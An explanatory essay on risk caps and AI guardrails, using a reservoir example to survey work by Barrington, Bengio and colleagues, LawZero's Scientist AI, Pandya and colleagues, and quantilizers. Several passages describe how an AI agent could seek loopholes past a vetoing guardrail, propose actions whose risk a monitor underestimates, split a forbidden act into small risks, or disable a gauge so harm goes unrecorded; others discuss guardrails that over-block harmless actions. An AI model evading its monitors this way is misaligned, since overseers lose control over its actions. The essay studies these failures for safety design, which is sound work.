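Valuable actions are often risky, so an operator who picks the most valuable action under the cap tends to pick one whose risk was underestimated. Suppose ten plans for the reservoir have a true flood risk of 0.2% and a gain of 10, and ten others have a true risk of 1% and a gain of 40. A flood causes a loss of 1,000, the cap is 0.5%, and the risk estimates have independent errors of half a power of ten, as in the earlier examples.

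1. Each of the riskier plans has a 27% chance of an estimate below the cap.
2. At least one of the ten therefore passes about 96% of the time.
3. A riskier plan that passes has an estimated value of at least 35, and the safer plans are worth less than 10, so the operator takes the riskier plan.

The operator nearly always ends up with twice the permitted risk. Adding more safe plans would not help, because the operator prefers any risky plan that passes.

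The usual remedy is a safety margin. With errors of half a power of ten, an estimate is too low by a factor of more than 6.6 only 5% of the time. If the operator divides the cap by 6.6, which lowers it to about 0.075%, an option with a true risk above 0.5% has less than a 5% chance of passing. The margin depends on the size of the errors:

| Typical error | Cap after the margin | Options that pass | Choice |
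|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Hold, slight rise, barrier | Slight rise |
| A quarter of a power of ten | 0.19% | Hold, barrier | Hold |
| Half a power of ten | 0.075% | Barrier | Barrier |
| One power of ten | 0.011% | None | None |

Lowering the cap a little makes the operator switch from the slight rise to holding the level. Lowering it further makes the operator choose the barrier, even though it has the largest possible loss, because the cap rules out every other option.

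These margins also give 95% confidence for only one option at a time. For 95% confidence that none of four unacceptable options will pass, the cap must be about 0.038% when errors are half a power of ten, a cap that even the barrier does not meet.

A better approach is to give each option its own margin. The estimate for holding the level might come from long flood records and be off by a factor of about 1.8. The estimate for the barrier depends on the assumption that its two gates fail independently, so it might be off by a factor of 10. The upper limits on the two risks are then about 0.26% and 2.2%, so holding the level meets the original cap of 0.5% and the barrier exceeds it. But this approach requires the operator to know how wrong each estimate is likely to be.

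### Small errors near the cap

In the second row of the table, the slight rise fails because its estimated risk of 0.2% is just above the cap of 0.194%. If a new calculation put the risk at 0.19%, the slight rise would pass, and the operator would gain 9 in expected value by switching to it from holding. An operator who maximised expected value would make the same choice before and after the new calculation, which would change the value of the slight rise by only 0.1.

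Small errors therefore cause larger losses under a cap. In the wedding example, a small error could reverse the choice only between options of nearly equal value, but under a cap it can reverse the choice between options of very different value. If true risks are spread evenly around the cap, a larger error puts more options on the wrong side of it, but the value lost from each wrongly excluded option stays the same. The average loss then grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square, so halving the error only halves the loss.

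An error in the other direction, which lets in an option just above the cap, does less damage because that option is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. But such a small difference in danger also makes it hard to justify giving up a large benefit to stay under the cap.

### Two skiers

A cap on the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk across decisions. An operator who takes 200 independent actions, each with a 0.5% risk of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk at 0.5%, each action's risk would have to be about 0.0025%, a twentieth of the barrier's estimated risk.

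Moral philosophers discuss this problem in connection with absolutism, the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong no matter how much good they do. Absolutists must decide what to do when an act might be of the forbidden kind. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers. The first prohibits an act if there is any chance that it is of the forbidden kind, which rules out almost everything. The second prohibits it only if this is certain, so the prohibition almost never applies. The third prohibits it if the probability is above a threshold, which works like a risk cap.

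The best-known objection to the threshold comes from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. On the absolutist view they consider, shooting him is permissible if he is doing it on purpose and forbidden if he is not, but nobody can be sure which is true. Now suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group. With illustrative figures:

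1. The threshold allows a shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is at most 5%.
2. Each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, so it is permissible to shoot the first and permissible to shoot the second.
3. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so it is forbidden to shoot both.

Sometimes two acts that are permissible separately are wrong together. In Huemer's example, cutting either of a bomb's two wires makes it safe, but cutting both sets it off. Shooting one skier, however, makes no difference to the other skier's innocence or to the people he threatens.

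### Caps on whole plans and lifetimes

A defender of the threshold can apply it to a whole sequence of acts. One may then shoot either skier but not both, so ten people die to avoid a further 3.8% risk of killing an innocent person.

Huemer finds this reply tolerable for pairs of acts but not for large numbers. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. A million convictions at that level would still punish about 50 innocent people, so the threshold would prohibit the whole system. Counting each person's acts separately also has odd results. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%.

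A lifetime limit makes more sense at a reservoir, where the owner may want the dam to last. If the owner accepts a 5% chance of a flood over 50 seasons, the operator can hold the water level every season, for a total risk of 4.9%. But the operator must decide whether past risks still count towards the limit. Charnes and colleagues make a related distinction between constraints on total probability and constraints on probability conditional on what the planner has already observed. After 49 seasons without a flood, an operator who counts past risks has almost none of the 5% left, while one who counts only future risks can use all of it in the last season and may fill the reservoir. If the operator counts only future risks and each season spreads a fresh 5% evenly over the remaining seasons, the total risk over the 50 seasons is about 20%.

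In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue instead that moral constraints protect individual people, and that a group has no further right of its own. Each skier has a claim against anyone who would shoot him on weak evidence, but nobody has a claim based on the 7.8%. The threshold therefore applies to each person separately, so one may shoot both skiers.

Huemer objects that a cap on each person's risk can favour far worse acts. Suppose the cap is 10% and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. Shooting the man exceeds the cap, while destroying a random city puts each person at a risk of only 10%, so the cap implies that the soldier should destroy a city. This seems a decisive objection to using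 a cap per person as the only limit, although such a cap could still be useful alongside a limit on total deaths.

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If the certainty of killing an innocent person has a large but finite weight W against an act, a probability *p* of killing one has weight *p* × W. Risks from separate acts then add up, and whether it is right to shoot the second skier doesn't depend on the first. Markowitz's fixed penalty for ruin uses the same idea. This approach removes the inconsistency but doesn't limit total risk, so an operator with 200 sufficiently profitable opportunities would still accept the 63% chance of harm.

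### Absolute constraints for AI systems

Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* for building absolute constraints into AI systems, even if absolutism is false as a moral theory. If a system calculates that killing millions of people would be best, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to be doing what its designers would want. The argument applies equally to errors in estimated values, and it is one of the better reasons for a cap, since nothing else stops a maximiser of expected value from acting on an estimate that makes a terrible act look worthwhile.

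Barrington's model, a simplified "proof of concept", works as follows:

1. Each outcome has a deontic weight, which is negative if the agent violates a duty. Suppose it is −1 for each person the agent kills.
2. The agent calculates each act's expected deontic weight.
3. The agent rounds this figure to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, which depends on the context.
4. The agent chooses the act with the highest rounded figure and uses ordinary expected value to break ties.

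If *n* is 0.01, a 0.4% risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.004, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify the risk. A 0.6% risk has an expected weight of −0.006, which rounds to −0.01, and no benefit can justify it if another act rounds to zero. For single deaths, this amounts to a risk cap of 0.5%. But a 0.1% risk of killing a hundred people has an expected weight of −0.1, so the agent would avoid it.

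The model therefore limits expected loss instead of the probability of harm, which also solves the problem with the barrier. If the reservoir operator limits expected loss to 5, holding the level (expected loss 1) and the slight rise (2) are allowed, while filling (20) and the barrier (50) are not. As the operator tightens the limit, holding the level is the last option left.

Barrington had earlier proposed a simpler model, in which the agent discards all acts below a fixed minimum and then maximises expected value. That model gave no rule for cases where no act passed. With rounding, acts that are all too risky can still tie, and the agent can then accept a tiny extra risk for a great benefit. But rounding also creates boundaries at 0.5%, 1.5%, 2.5% and so on, and a small change in an estimate near any of them can reverse the choice.

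An agent of this kind also violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something when E is true, and also when E is false, you ought to do it. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. Ronnie ought not to fire in that case, having a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If an empty chamber is in line, Ronnie ought not to fire either, because firing will only frighten Amber. But when Ronnie doesn't know which chamber is in line, the 1% risk of killing is low enough to round to zero, so Ronnie ought to fire, because a 1% chance of preventing many deaths outweighs frightening Amber.

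1. If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was in line, he ought not to fire, because he would certainly kill Amber.
2. If he knew that an empty chamber was in line, he ought not to fire, because he would frighten her for nothing.
3. Since he doesn't know, he ought to fire, because the risk is permissible and firing might save many lives.

Barrington considers this reasonable for an absolutist, since Ronnie's uncertainty removes the prohibition but leaves the possible benefit. But if Ronnie could check the chamber first, he would not fire, no matter what he found, and many people might die. Under the model, he should therefore not look, and discouraging people from inspecting the gun or the dam is a serious flaw in a safety rule.

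### Irrationality and pressure from training

Critics of such agents often use value pumps, which are series of choices that leave an agent certainly worse off than it could have been. Barrington replies that these critics judge an agent only by the value of its outcomes. An absolutist who gives up value to keep a duty has done what absolutism requires, and so is not worse off by its own standards. This is a good answer when the agent loses value by refusing to kill. It is less convincing in Ronnie's case, where the rule recommends ignorance so that he is permitted to risk killing someone.

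A related worry is that advanced AI systems would learn to drop their constraints because maximisers of expected value earn more reward. Barrington answers that this depends on what the training rewards, and describes two designs:

- The reward depends on the risk an act takes as well as on its result. If a painkiller cures headaches but kills half the patients, training penalises the system for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. Breaking the constraint then never maximises reward.
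- One module maximises reward, and a second module vetoes any act that is too risky. The first module can affect the world only through the second, so it learns that forbidden acts are worth nothing to it.

Both answers seem right but incomplete. The second design doesn't push the system to abandon its constraint, but it trains the first module to find acts that pass the veto. If the veto depends on heuristic risk estimates, the most rewarding of these acts will often be ones whose risk the second module has underestimated, as with the 20 reservoir plans. Barrington accepts that a system may look for loopholes and that designers must specify its duties precisely. One such loophole is splitting a forbidden act into many small risks, which Barrington suggests closing by rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk.

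### Near-optimal and safe policies

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer calculate how accurate a world model must be to support a proof about the decisions based on it. The model may come from expertise, heuristics, physical theory, data or a mixture of these. They imagine an AI system that makes repeated decisions for a society, such as setting taxes, and measure its success by people's welfare over time, giving less weight to later welfare.

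They define two standards for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every situation:

- A policy is probably approximately aligned if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected welfare is within ε of the best that any policy could achieve.
- A policy is safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leads to situations from which the best possible policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at least ω.

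They prove that a policy of the first kind exists if the model's error is below:

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each period's welfare relative to the period before, and ΔW is the range of possible total welfare. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, for the situation and action where the model is least accurate.

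For the second standard, Berdoz and Wattenhofer start with any policy, even one whose workings nobody understands, and block every action whose estimated value is below a minimum. The minimum includes a margin that grows with the model's error, as the margin on the risk cap does.

A divergence of *d* means that the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most √(*d*/2). This makes the two requirements easier to compare. The figures below assume a discount factor of 0.9 and a minimum welfare of zero, and ignore sampling error:

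| Guarantee | Largest error allowed in any event's probability |
|---|---|
| Welfare within 10% of the maximum from the best achievable | 0.025 percentage points |
| Welfare within 50% of the maximum from the best achievable | 0.125 percentage points |
| At least 90% of maximum welfare remains achievable | 0.45 percentage points |
| At least 50% of maximum welfare remains achievable | 2.25 percentage points |

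For the same tolerance, the safety guarantee allows 18 times as much error as the guarantee of near-optimality. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, it allows about 200 times as much. This is because a safe policy only has to keep each action above a fixed level, while a near-optimal policy has to choose well in every period, and small losses from slightly wrong choices add up.

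The safety figures are a best case, however, because at those errors only an action with a perfect estimated score would pass. With a less accurate model, fewer actions pass, and eventually none do, so the policy stops acting. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that society is then probably not in a destructive state, since the earlier actions were safe. This doesn't help a reservoir operator much, because they have to set some water level. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still lead to good decisions, though no one could prove it.

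"Safe" here refers to the average outcome, so an action with a 1% chance of ruin can count as safe if the outcomes in the other 99% of cases are good enough. An operator who wants to limit the probability of ruin still needs a separate cap.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that measuring a model's accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities, and suggest using a cautious estimate instead. The guarantee then depends on a heuristic estimate. If the model gives a probability of zero to something that can actually happen, its divergence from the true probabilities is infinite and the method should certify no action. But an operator who has overlooked that possibility will enter a finite estimate of the divergence, and the method will still certify actions that the proof does not cover.

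## Judging risk by several theories of the world

A guardrail blocks a proposed action when the action's estimated risk is above a cap. With a single world model, the guardrail uses that model's estimate. But an operator often has several theories that all fit the data and yet give very different risks for the same action, so the guardrail has to reduce those risks to one number. It can average them, giving more weight to the theories that the data support best, or it can use the highest risk given by any theory that is still plausible.

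### Three theories about a tunnel

Suppose a storm is coming, and the reservoir operator wants to lower the water by opening an old spillway tunnel that nobody has used for decades. Three theories about the tunnel fit the survey data. Each has a posterior, which is its probability once the operator has taken the data into account. The figures are illustrative:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of flood if the tunnel opens | Product |
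|---|---|---|---|
| The tunnel is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The lining is cracked | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| The tunnel crosses a fault | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

Averaging adds the products, which gives 1.44%. If the posteriors and the flood probabilities are right, about 144 in 10,000 such decisions would end in a flood. Ordinary expected utility theory uses this average as the probability of harm, without considering a worst case.

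Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study two more cautious rules:

- The largest-product rule finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability. Here it selects the fault and gives 90%.
- The plausible-set rule ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept.

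When α is 0.05, the cracked lining stays in the set, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. The fault drops out, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1, so the rule gives 5%. When α is 0.005, the fault stays in and the rule gives 90%. With a risk cap of 2%, the operator may open the tunnel under averaging, but not under the largest-product rule or the plausible-set rule at either value of α.

The plausible-set rule is a worst-case rule that leaves out the least likely theories. As α approaches 0, it takes the worst case over every theory with a posterior above 0. As α approaches 1, it uses only the most probable theory and is no longer cautious. In this example, any α above about 0.091 gives a risk of 0.1%, a fourteenth of the average.

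Bengio and colleagues explain the case for caution with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging works like a vote, so the majority can outvote the member who is right. If the tunnel crosses a fault, averaging allows an action that will almost certainly flood the valley. The cautious rules prevent this by blocking the action, even though it has a more than 98% chance of being harmless by the operator's own figures.

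Averaging also depends on posteriors that are hard to estimate. If the fault's posterior were above 1.6% instead of 1%, the average would exceed the cap, and few geologists could tell those two figures apart. This error would not change the cautious rules' estimates, but those estimates can change abruptly at other posteriors. If the fault's posterior fell just below 0.5%, the estimates from the largest-product rule and the plausible-set rule with an α of 0.005 would both drop from 90% to 5%, while the average would hardly change.

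### What the harm bounds prove

Bengio and colleagues prove bounds on the true probability of harm for someone who does not know which theory is true. Their results all assume that one could list the theories, possibly in an infinite list, and that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero.

Proposition 3.3 concerns the largest-product rule. It assumes in addition that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that no two theories make identical predictions. The true theory then eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. From that point on, the rule never underestimates the risk:

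1. Let *c* be the theory with the largest product and *t* the true theory.
2. The posterior of *c* times its harm probability is at least the posterior of *t* times its harm probability.
3. The posterior of *c* is no higher than the posterior of *t*.
4. The harm probability under *c* must therefore be at least as high as under *t*.

The operator cannot tell from the proposition when that point has come. If the three posteriors were 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, the cracked lining would have the largest product, 0.015, and the rule would give an estimate of 5%. If the fault were real, that estimate would be too low by a factor of 18.

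The more similar two theories' predictions are, the longer it takes to tell them apart. If the true flood risk is 0.1% a season and a rival theory predicts 1%, it typically takes nearly 700 seasons of data to shift the odds by a factor of 100 in favour of the true theory. It takes even longer when the theories differ only in what they predict for a rare storm.

Independent draws are also unrealistic, since the climate changes and the operator's decisions affect later observations. Propositions 4.3 and 4.5 drop this assumption. They rely on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, for example, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.5%.

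Bengio and colleagues explain this limit using a share whose price is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, this price does not rise on average. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, wait for that rise and make a profit on average. That is impossible if the price is never expected to rise, so the chance is at most 5%.

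Proposition 4.3 takes the largest product and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. With the same prior and δ, this gives 0.009/0.005, or 180%. The bound is valid but useless, since no probability can exceed 100%.

Proposition 4.5 is stronger. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one, for every action and at every time. With a prior of 10% and a δ of 5%, α must be below 0.005, so the operator has to accept the estimate of 90%. With an α of 0.05, even a 90% guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior above one half. To choose α, the operator therefore needs to know the true theory's prior, but nobody knows which theory is true.

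### When the true theory is missing

Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the data under that theory, so a theory with a prior of zero stays at zero however well it fits. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory is left out. The coin is fair, but the only two theories considered put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%, with equal priors.

1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5.
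2. After 10,000 tosses, one side is typically ahead by about 100. The odds between the theories are then more than 10¹⁷ to one.
3. The lead changes hands infinitely often, so the posterior never settles. It swings from near-certainty in one false theory to near-certainty in the other.

If heads is the harmful event, the true risk is 50%. Whenever tails is ahead by 100, averaging gives 40%, and so do both cautious rules, unless α is almost zero.

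With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on whichever theories come closest to predicting the data. But the theory that best predicts ordinary rainfall may be badly wrong about a tunnel that has never been open in a storm. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, checking that the set contains an adequate theory for an AI system with open-ended uses amounts to the same safety problem the bound was meant to solve. This objection is strong for a general-purpose system but weaker for a narrow question, because engineers can list with some confidence the ways a tunnel might fail.

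Adding more theories makes the list more likely to include the true one but lowers the average prior probability per theory. With a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 5 in 100 million. With α that low, almost any theory that predicts disaster counts as plausible unless the data clearly refute it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Their bandit has ten arms and works as follows:

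1. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and the agent can see them. A hidden list determines which features pay.
2. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay. The actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1.
3. The agent starts with equal priors for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward. It tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.
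4. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps.
5. The guardrail removes any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above the cap. If it removes all ten, the episode ends.

The threshold is about as high as the best arm's average reward, so safety conflicts directly with profit. An arm that pays exactly the threshold on average explodes half the time, while one that pays two points less explodes about 2% of the time. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, one of which cheats by using the true list:

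| Guardrail | Explosions and rewards |
|---|---|
| True theory | Almost no explosions with a low cap, but many with a cap of 10% |
| Averaging | No explosions with a low cap, but many with a higher one; generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Largest product | Few explosions and little reward |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Rarely blocks an arm; many explosions |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Blocks almost every arm, even with a high cap; few explosions and little reward |

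A cap of 10% leads to many explosions even with perfect knowledge because the risk accumulates over 25 steps. Raising α increased the reward up to a point, but with a cap of 10%, very high values of α began to reduce it because early explosions cut the episodes short.

At intermediate values of α, the plausible-set rule performed much like averaging. Sometimes it had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. This evidence gives little reason to prefer the plausible-set rule, which is more complicated.

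However, the experiment tested averaging under ideal conditions. The researchers drew each hidden list from the agent's own prior, and the agent could calculate its posterior exactly, so the average was calibrated by design. Caution is most useful when the prior or the posterior is wrong, and the experiment did not test those cases.

With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee also requires a very small α, below about 0.00005. In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random and explosions did not end episodes. With larger values of α, the plausible-set rule overestimated the risk far more often than the proof requires. But when an arm's true risk was 50%, the rule usually underestimated it if α was large. The good overall record came from less dangerous arms, so the rule was least reliable for the arms that most needed blocking.

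### Overcaution, approximation and loopholes

A theory can fit any amount of data and still predict disaster from a harmless action. For example, nobody has opened the tunnel in a storm, so no record refutes the theory that opening it then would destroy the valley. A guardrail that relies on this theory blocks the one action that could refute it. Bengio and colleagues do not yet have a bound on how much is lost through such caution. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. This would help with routine actions, but it requires someone who already knows which actions are safe.

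Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all plausible theories of the real world, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network to estimate it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power increases, even if the amount of data stays the same, so more powerful computers would make the guardrail safer. This is an advantage over methods that need more examples of harm, but the argument doesn't bound the estimate's error at the computing power an operator has today.

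Approximation can also hurt the cautious rules more than it hurts averaging. If the search for theories misses the fault, the average falls from 1.44% to about 0.55%, a factor of 2.6. The largest-product rule's estimate falls from 90% to 5%, a factor of 18, as does the plausible-set rule's estimate with an α of 0.005. These rules depend on finding the most alarming plausible theory, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

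An agent might also learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, as it might with Barrington's module that vetoes risky acts. A cautious rule offers some protection, because a plan passes only if its risk looks low under every plausible theory. This helps a great deal if the errors under different theories are independent, but if one neural network supplies all the probabilities, a single flaw could make them all too low. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

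Judging risk by several theories can partly protect against tampering with records. For example, one theory might count any flood as harm, and another only a flood that the gauges record. While the gauges work, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. A small enough α keeps both in the plausible set. If the first theory also counts disabling a gauge as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Averaging over the theories would block it too if the first theory's posterior was above the cap. But if an attempt succeeded, the false records would count as evidence against the right theory.

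### Scientist AI as a risk estimator

LawZero, a nonprofit organisation with Yoshua Bengio as its scientific director, is developing an AI system called Scientist AI to supply these probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind its design. The system's central component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes a second component that generates hypotheses and explanations. Nobody has to trust this generator, because the Predictor evaluates its output.

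Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest:

- The training data separate facts from claims. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. The Predictor learns from the fact that he wrote it and treats the claim itself as a hypothesis.
- Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Otherwise, the Predictor might learn to give answers that bring about particular results.

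The Predictor's target is the posterior average, so its guardrail averages over theories instead of selecting a cautious one. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. It blocks the answer when release would multiply the odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by more than a set factor.

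In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, and the system would return no prediction.

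A guardrail that limits how much an answer can multiply the odds of harm does not cap the risk itself. Raising the risk from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while raising it from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies them by 1,000. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum for very small probabilities, which can keep the guardrail from blocking answers over tiny increases in risk. But if harm is already likely, the guardrail can still allow an answer that adds ten percentage points to the risk.

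Their main theorem concerns dangerous Predictors, meaning those that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount even with the guardrail in place:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their distance from the training target. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof only adds up the groups, so the result depends on whether R and C are both small.

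Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can severely harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each user. If each mistake has an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 mistakes is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the example greatly understates the risk if the mistakes share a cause. A Predictor that misjudges one style of conversation might approve all 10,000 messages, and the probability of all 10,000 mistakes could then be close to 1%.

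They argue that C is small because training never rewards the Predictor for causing harm, and so does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding enough dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

The theorem does not cover ordinary estimation error either. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument leaves out one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and larger AI agents that use the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues measure safety by the posterior, not by the true probabilities, so a hazard that the data do not reveal can go unnoticed. They also assume that the posterior's own guardrail is safe enough over a series of answers. There is a separate argument that the Predictor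 will rarely be confident when the posterior is not, but it assumes that training converges on the posterior.

Like the earlier bounds, the design assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing any theory that can be written as a computer program, whatever its length. This is a good answer to the worry that the list is too short, but the prior they suggest favours short programs exponentially. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory 100 bits longer than its rival starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. No practical α would be small enough for the guarantee in Proposition 4.5 to apply. Averaging needs no α, but the true theory would barely affect the average until a great deal of data supported it.

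### When refusing is dangerous

Scientist AI's guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that an AI agent would need a safe default action. The operator at the tunnel is in such a situation. Suppose that if the tunnel stays shut, the storm has a 4% chance of flooding the valley under all three theories:

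| Rule | Risk if the tunnel opens | Risk if it stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.44% | 4% |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 5% | 4% |
| Plausible set, α = 0.005 | 90% | 4% |

A guardrail that uses either cautious rule with a 2% cap blocks opening the tunnel and never calculates the 4%. An operator who applies the cautious rules to both options would still keep the tunnel shut, although doing so nearly triples the average risk. A guardrail would be more useful if it could find a third option, such as opening the tunnel only slightly.

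Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, design guardrails that replace a dangerous action instead of just refusing it. They borrow the method from control theory, the engineering of systems such as autopilots. The guardrail has a monitor and a recovery policy:

1. The designers define a margin, such as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle. The margin is negative once harm has occurred.
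2. For each proposed action, the monitor estimates the smallest margin that would ever occur if the system took the action and then did everything possible to stay safe.
3. If that margin is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the recovery policy supplies a different action.

Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop. If it brakes at once when it is 45 metres from a wall, it stops 5 metres short, so its smallest future margin is 5 metres. At 35 metres it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the wall by braking. A monitor that checks only one step ahead would detect the danger too late.

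Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model as both monitor and recovery policy by letting it learn from the outcomes of simulated actions. In one experiment, it steered a car past obstacles using only written descriptions of the scene. They compared it with other language models and with a guardrail that knew the car's exact position:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
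| Guardrail with exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail with written descriptions | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Recovery policy that learned from a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two GPT models are no longer current, but the third row suggests that learning from outcomes matters, since it gave much better results than learning from another model's opinion about each action. The monitor was still too optimistic, identifying only 56% of the proposed actions from which the recovery policy could not rescue the car.

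The researchers then used the guardrail to supervise three other language models as they drove, and compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, which stops when it detects danger. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car. It did not help more cars reach the goal, and a real car at speed could still be in danger after the guardrail intervened. Giving LlamaGuard a recovery policy did not help much either, because its monitor checked only one step ahead and often left too little time to recover. The researchers' guardrail, which had learned detection and recovery together, had the highest success rate with all three models.

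A shopping experiment gave weaker evidence. An AI agent could remove up to five items from an online cart before checkout and had to bring the total below $50. The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts. The base model the guardrail was trained from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts could easily be due to chance. In one run, a larger model removed several cheap items first and reached checkout with a total of $118.98. The guardrail brought the same cart down to $40.94.

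In the last experiment, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated human driver. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. The rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who followed advice only when it sounded urgent. The researchers had told the guardrail which way to steer, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver rather than to judge the danger.

Pandya and colleagues point out that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm. The dam's engineers would have to decide which theory of the tunnel to build into the simulator. If the simulated tunnel is always sound, the guardrail might well learn to recover from high water by opening the tunnel.

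## Rules that limit how hard an estimate is optimised

An operator who ranks a thousand plans by estimated value and takes the top one is choosing the plan whose estimate is most likely to be inflated. One remedy is to choose a plan ranked below the top, which gives up some estimated value but reduces exposure to the worst errors.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a rule of this kind called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. The rule starts from a base distribution of actions trusted to be fairly safe, such as those people ordinarily take. The agent ranks these actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top share *q*. If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximiser that considers only actions in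 the base distribution.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. Let D(*a*) and Q(*a*) be the probabilities of action *a* under the base distribution and the quantilizer.

1. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action in the top share by *q* and gives every other action a probability of 0. An action on the boundary gets something in between. So Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q* for every action.
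2. Let C(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(*a*) × C(*a*) over all actions.
3. By step 1, this is at most the sum of D(*a*) × C(*a*)/*q*, which is the expected cost of the base distribution divided by *q*.

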